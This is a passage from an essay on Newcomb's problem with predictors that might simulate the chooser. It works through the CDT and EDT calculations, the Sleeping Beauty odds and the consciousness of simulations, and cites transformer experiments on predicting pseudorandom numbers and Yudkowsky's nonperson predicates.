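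Pseudorandom number generators are a harder test, because the network has to discover a calculation. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, used generators that multiply the previous number by a constant, add another constant and take the remainder after division. With the divisor fixed, their transformers learned to continue sequences whose other two constants had not appeared in training, for divisors up to 2<sup>32</sup>. The networks had learned to represent each number by digits based on the divisor's factors, rather than simply repeating the generator's steps.

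A small example shows why such digits help. A generator starts with 7 and repeatedly multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. The sequence runs 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on, which looks fairly irregular. Because 16 is a power of two, the natural digits are binary. But the last binary digit alternates between 1 and 0, and the last two digits repeat every four steps. A predictor can fill in those digits by looking back four places, without knowing that the generator multiplies by 5 and adds 3.

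When the divisor was new to the network as well, it first estimated the divisor from the numbers it had seen and then used factorizations to make its prediction. The generator does neither, because it already has its constants. A predictor that starts with less information than the agent may have to take steps that the agent doesn't.

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), Tao and Barkeshli report that their networks could reliably predict some generators that scramble their hidden state and reveal only part of it, even when each output was a single bit. The number of outputs a network needed grew roughly as the square root of the divisor, so a divisor four times larger required about twice as many. The largest divisor they tried was 2<sup>22</sup>, about four million. An ordinary computer could try every hidden state of such a generator, so these results do not threaten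 generators built for cryptography.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues give an example of accurate prediction with much less of the source's structure. They trained a transformer that learned to predict the orbits of planets well. But it was hard to adapt to other problems in Newtonian mechanics, which should have been easy if it had predicted the orbits by working out the forces. It behaved as if it had learned rules of thumb that worked only for the original task.

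The sources in all these experiments are far simpler than a person. But the planet results show that a predictor can be accurate on the cases it was trained on without having learned the law behind them. A predictor of people could be tested in the same way, by changing how people choose and checking whether its forecasts are still right.

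## What a simulating predictor would mean for the chooser

A predictor that uses good rules of thumb might be as accurate as one that runs a conscious copy of the chooser, but the difference matters to the chooser. If the predictor runs a conscious copy of her, she may be that copy, and taking one box may then be the right choice under causal decision theory.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student, argues for this conclusion. In a comment, the student sets out the order of events, which goes roughly like this:

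1. The predictor scans the real person and starts a simulation of her mind.
2. The copy finds herself in front of two boxes, and the predictor falsely tells her that it has already made its forecast.
3. The copy chooses. The predictor then puts the million in the real opaque box if she took one box, and leaves it empty if she took both.
4. The real person faces the real boxes and chooses.

The copy's choice comes before the predictor fills the real box, so it can cause the million to be there. The real person's choice comes too late for that. But neither of them knows which one she is. As Aaronson points out, she can't find out by pinching herself, because the copy would do the same and feel the same pinch. *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* (Treutlein, 2017) adds that a simulation that knew it was a simulation would no longer serve its purpose. It might choose differently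 from the real person, who doesn't know whether she is the copy.

One reader of the forum post objected that this is backward causation under another name, since it ties a present decision to an earlier one. Someone replied that there are two people making two decisions, which will probably be the same. Not knowing which of them you are is an ordinary kind of ignorance, and CDT has no special difficulty with it. You might similarly know that you are descended from someone famous, but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

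### What one box is worth

Neal assumes that the chooser wants the real person to get as much money as possible, whichever of the two she is. The real person's payoff then depends on the chooser's decision, on which of the two she is, and on what the other one does:

| | You are real, the copy took one box | You are real, the copy took both | You are the copy, the real person will take one box | You are the copy, the real person will take both |
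|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

If you are real, taking one box costs $1,000 whatever the copy did. If you are the copy, it gains the real person $1,000,000 whatever she goes on to do. With even odds of being either, the advantage of taking one box under CDT is

1/2 × 1,000,000 − 1/2 × 1,000 = $499,500

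The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in this calculation, but it does matter for EDT, which favours one box by $999,000 × R, or $998,900 at an accuracy of 0.9999. That is about twice CDT's figure of $499,500, because CDT counts only what your own decision causes. EDT also treats your choice as evidence of what the other chooser does, so it includes the benefit of her probably taking one box too. If both choosers take one box, the two gains of $499,500 add up to $999,000.

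So the theories lead to the same choice with this predictor, and the case can't help anyone decide between them. Neal thinks this also weakens the intuitive support for EDT. Many people feel it would be foolish to take both boxes when the predictor is almost never wrong. If such accuracy requires simulation, they may be right for a reason that also counts under CDT. For a predictor that uses categories, Neal still recommends taking both boxes.

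In his 2006 paper, Neal uses the same idea to answer one of Nozick's arguments for taking both boxes. Nozick says that a friend who could see into the boxes would certainly advise you to take both, so you should follow that advice even though the friend can't give it. Neal replies that if you are the copy, there may be no friend there. He thinks that a friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking one box. This seems right only if the friend might be part of the simulation too. A friend who knew he was looking into the real boxes would know the predictor had finished, and could only recommend taking the extra $1,000.

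The forum post applies this reasoning to *counterfactual mugging*, in which a predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $1,000,000, provided it forecasts that you would have paid after tails. Under CDT, you should ordinarily refuse, since paying can't change how the coin landed. But if the predictor makes its forecast by simulating you being asked, you may be in the simulation when you are asked. If the odds of that are even, the expected value of paying is 1/2 × 1,000,000 − 1/2 × 100, or $499,950.

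### How likely the simulation has to be

Neal considers only a chooser who knows that the predictor uses simulation, or who has inferred it because she can't explain the accuracy in any other way. But CDT can favour one box for someone who is much less sure. Let *c* be the probability that you are the copy. Taking one box is better when

*c* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *c*) × 1,000

which holds whenever *c* is above 1/1001, or about 0.1 per cent.

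Someone who has read about category predictors might think there is only a 1 per cent chance that this predictor runs a conscious copy of her. If she divides that 1 per cent equally between being the copy and being the original, *c* is 0.5 per cent, five times the break-even figure. Taking one box is then worth $4,005 more than taking both ($5,000 − $995). Even a quite weak argument from reliability to simulation could therefore give her a good reason to take only one box.

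The break-even probability is this low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If the large prize were $10,000, *c* would have to be above 1/11, so she would need to think it at least 18 per cent likely that the predictor runs a copy of her, which is harder to justify from its track record alone.

Some choosers can reasonably set *c* at zero or negligibly above it. One might have watched the predictor sort people by their bowling scores, which requires no simulation. Another might be convinced that no computer program has experiences, and so conclude from her own experiences that she isn't a program.

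### A predictor that is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues show how to apply the argument to a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. The chooser can think of the predictor as tossing a coin to decide whether to simulate her. If the coin lands tails, the predictor simulates her and fills the box if the copy takes one box. If the coin lands heads, the predictor fills the box at random. It is therefore right every time after tails and half the time after heads, which averages out at 75 per cent.

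A chooser in front of the boxes could be the real person after the coin landed heads, the real person after it landed tails, or the copy, in which case the coin must have landed tails. Philosophers disagree about how likely she should think it is that she is the copy, because the case has the same structure as a well-known puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters wake Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to make her forget the earlier waking. The puzzle is how likely she should think it is, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

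*Halfers* say 1/2, because Beauty always knew that she would wake at least once and has learned nothing since. *Thirders* say 1/3, because on average only a third of the wakings follow heads. Neal defended the thirder answer in 2006, partly with a bet that Beauty can accept each time she wakes. It pays her $2 if the coin landed tails and costs her $3 if it landed heads. A halfer would refuse the bet. But over two typical tosses, one heads and one tails, Beauty would win $2 twice and lose $3 once by accepting, for a net gain of $1.

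Halfers put the chooser's probability of being the copy at 1/4, and thirders put it at 1/3. CDT favours taking one box by $249,250 on the halfers' figure and by about $332,700 on the thirders', so this dispute doesn't affect what she should do.

Thirders and halfers disagree about how likely the chooser is to be the simulated copy, but this affects CDT's advice only when the predictor is barely better than chance. A predictor with accuracy R can be modelled as one that simulates the chooser with probability 2R − 1 and otherwise guesses. CDT favours taking one box once the probability of being the copy exceeds 1/1001. Thirders put that probability at (2R − 1)/(2R), so for them CDT switches to one box when R passes 0.5005, exactly where EDT does. Halfers put it at R − 1/2, so for them CDT switches at about 0.501.

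### Three imperfect simulations

Neal works out the case of a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. The real person and each copy independently take one box with the same probability *p*. The probability that at least two of the three copies take one box is

*q* = 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>3</sup>

and the real person receives, on average, 1,000,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *p*).

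If she and her copies always take one box, she gets exactly $1 million. But she does slightly better if *p* is 0.99983. She then takes the extra $1,000 about once in 6,000 times, which is worth about 17 cents on average. If only one copy takes both boxes, she loses nothing, because the other two outvote it. Two or more copies take both boxes only about once in 12 million times, which costs her about 8 cents on average. Her net gain is about 8 cents.

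The same value of *p* comes out if we take the point of view of someone who doesn't know which of the four she is. She has a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case taking one box costs $1,000. She has a 3/4 chance of being a copy, but her choice then matters only if the other two copies disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

−1/4 × 1,000 + 3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 1,000,000

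This is zero when *p* is 0.99983, so she has no reason to regret either result of her randomizing.

Neal concludes that we shouldn't treat the copies and the original as one person who necessarily makes a single choice. If they always acted alike, the real person would get $1 million when they all took one box and $1,000 when they all took both, so any randomizing would lose money. The extra eight cents comes from cases where the real person takes both boxes and most of the copies take only one. This is a good objection to the claim that the copies must *act* alike, but it doesn't rule out a looser kind of unity, since Neal's calculation assumes that all four use the same *p*.

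The formula also implies that CDT can recommend taking both boxes. If *p* is zero, so that everyone always takes both boxes, the advantage of taking one box is −$250. A chooser who expects her copies to take both would do the same, because no single copy could change the majority. All four would be following CDT, and the real person would leave with $1,000. This can't happen with one copy, whose choice always settles what goes in the box. The break-even figure of 1/1001 therefore applies to a predictor that runs a single simulation. With a majority vote, the chooser must also consider how the other copies are likely to choose.

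### Which predictors fit the model

Cooper and colleagues ask how far simulations can replace predictors. Suppose the chooser takes one box with probability *p*, and let *F*(*p*) be the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. If the predictor runs one perfect simulation, *F*(*p*) = *p*. The formula for *q* above gives *F*(*p*) for Neal's majority of three.

They prove that a fixed number of independent simulations can reproduce *F* if and only if the probabilities of filling the box and of leaving it empty can both be written as polynomials in *p* and 1 − *p* with no negative coefficients. The function *F*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*), for example, fails this test. A predictor using it always fills the box for someone who tosses a fair coin, and never fills it for someone who is certain to take one box or certain to take both. If the predictor ran ten simulations and all ten copies took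 both boxes, it would have to leave the box empty, because the chooser might be someone who always takes both. But ten copies of the coin-tosser will all take both boxes with probability 1/1,024, so the predictor would sometimes leave the box empty for the coin-tosser too.

The predictor gets closer to the rule by running more simulations, but never matches it exactly. It could run *N* copies, find the share *x* that take one box, and fill the real box with probability 4*x*(1 − *x*). For someone who tosses a fair coin, it would fill the box with probability 1 − 1/*N*, which is 99 per cent for a hundred copies. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulations can approximate *F* as closely as one likes if *F* is continuous, that is, has no sudden jumps. If *F* also has a slope everywhere, they can assign the odds without modelling any simulations. They do this by giving more weight to a prediction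 the more strongly it responds to small changes in *p*.

With these odds, which extend the thirder answer, CDT always accepts the policy that would have been best to commit to in advance, but it may also accept bad ones. In one example, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, one twin wakes and chooses twice. CDT accepts three policies for the other twin: never cooperating, cooperating about 36 per cent of the time (the worst policy available to her), and cooperating about 88 per cent of the time (the best).

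The method can break down when *F* has a jump. Nozick's rule about random events creates one, because even the slightest chance of taking both boxes leaves the opaque box empty. No limited number of simulations could reliably distinguish a one in a million chance from none. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with a jump, CDT rejects the best policy under any reasonable assignment of probabilities. Roughly, an assignment is reasonable if the chooser gives some probability to being each exact copy of her that may exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

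### Is anyone inside the predictor?

The argument so far requires the simulation to be conscious. Neal assumes functionalism, but he considers what follows if a detailed simulation would be a *zombie*, which behaves like a person but has no experiences. You know that you have experiences, so you would know that you weren't the simulation. Neal thinks you should then treat the predictor like one that uses categories, and take both boxes.

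A chooser who is unsure about functionalism can still use the break-even probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the predictor simulates her in detail, and a 50 per cent chance that such a simulation would be conscious. The chance that she has a conscious copy is then 5 per cent. If she assigns half of that probability to being the copy, *c* is 2.5 per cent, 25 times the break-even probability. The zombie objection therefore works only for someone who is nearly certain that simulations lack consciousness.

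Cooper and colleagues suggest that a chooser might identify with anything sure to act as she does, because perhaps whether she identifies with something should depend only on how it behaves or functions. This would avoid the question of consciousness.

This is hard to accept if the odds are supposed to express the chooser's real doubt about where she is. She might know that the forecast is a mark beside her name in a list of bowling scores, and she can hardly think there is a one in three chance that she is that mark. The odds may still be a convenient way to make CDT recommend what EDT would have committed to in advance, which is how Cooper and colleagues define the best policy. But a supporter of CDT need not accept that standard. Cooper and colleagues also note that if the predictor relies on the chooser's genes, a commitment she makes after birth has no effect on the forecast.

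Even if simulations are conscious, it isn't obvious how many people there are. Neal raises this problem for artificial agents, which a predictor could copy exactly. If two computers run the same program in identical surroundings, there might be two conscious beings or only one. If we count two, we have to decide whether a single computer that does every step twice, to catch errors, also contains two. If we count one, we have to decide whether a barely visible difference in colour between the surroundings would make it two. The even odds in Neal's main calculation depend on counting the original and the copy separately, though the odds would have to be very uneven to change what CDT recommends.

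### A copy who doesn't care

The copy will never spend the money, because Neal presumes that she will stop existing soon after she decides, whichever boxes she takes. If she cares only about what happens to her, nothing she does in the simulation matters to her. A chooser who cares only about herself should therefore decide as if she were the real person. EDT then recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, as in the original problem. The forum post admits that the theory may fail here.

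Aaronson deals with the difficulty by stipulating that the chooser's goal is to maximize the earnings of the "you" in the real world. Neal pointed out in 2006 that some choosers may already have planned to give the money to a good cause, which gives them the same reason to want it whether or not they are real.

In his 2026 paper, Neal goes further and doubts that an indifferent copy makes sense, because her thoughts are almost identical to the real person's and she is never sure that she isn't the real person. He also argues that who I am changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would not care about her future self.

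This last argument isn't decisive. My future self will remember what I am thinking now, whereas the real person will never remember anything the copy thought. So a copy could consistently care about people who continue her memories but not about the person she was copied from. But she needs to care only slightly for CDT to favour one box. At even odds of being the copy, it is enough that the copy values a dollar for the real person at more than a tenth of a cent.

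### Is it still Newcomb's problem?

A chooser who thinks she may be the copy can't be sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes, so Neal accepts that one could say the simulation breaks the terms of the problem. If it does, he maintains, Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. If we allow the simulation, he thinks taking one box is usually right.

For the person in front of the boxes, this is mostly a question of what to call her situation. She still has to choose, and the calculation is the same either way. The question matters more to philosophers who use the problem to test theories of choice. If they exclude simulating predictors, they can't cite how attractive taking one box is at an accuracy of 0.9999 unless they can describe another way for the predictor to be that accurate.

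An anonymous commenter on Aaronson's blog raised the related worry that a simulator can't really commit itself to anything, because it can wait until you have chosen before deciding what is in the simulated boxes. Aaronson replied that the copy is trying to earn money for the real person, whose boxes obey the ordinary laws of physics, so the copy should reason about boxes that obey those laws, whatever the simulator could do to the simulated ones.

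Neal mentions, but sets aside, the more disturbing possibility that there is no real person at all, or no real money. Anyone who knows that a predictor can simulate her mind might wonder about this, but it gives her no reason to prefer either option. If there is no money, neither option pays anything, so her decision should depend on the cases where somebody will get paid.

### The people a predictor would create

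If simulations of this kind are conscious, the predictor creates a person each time it runs a simulation and ends her life once it has the answer. A programmer who filled in a lookup table by running the chooser from each of 2<sup>300</sup> internal states would create that many people to predict one person's choice.

In *Nonperson Predicates*, a 2008 essay on artificial intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that the model that best predicts a human being may be detailed enough to be a person in its own right. If you asked such a model of Yudkowsky whether it was conscious, it would say that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and seemed to have experiences, for much the same reasons that he would. He thinks any sufficiently powerful mind will probably create such people automatically when it tries to model humans as accurately as possible, unless it has some reason not to.

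*[SEQ RERUN] Nonperson Predicates*, a post that reopened discussion of the essay, summarises the safeguard Yudkowsky wants, which is a test that an AI could apply to its models of people. The test must never classify a conscious mind as unconscious, but it may make the opposite mistake, because that would only stop the AI from using some harmless models.

Such a test would presumably allow Neal's two-category predictor, which consists of a few percentages. It would probably forbid simulating a whole brain, since nobody can show that the simulation would be unconscious. The predictor couldn't find out by asking the simulation, because an accurate simulation would give the real person's answer whether or not it had experiences. A scrupulous predictor might therefore have to accept more mistakes about people whose choices depend on a passing memory, if the only way to foresee that memory is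 to create someone who has it.
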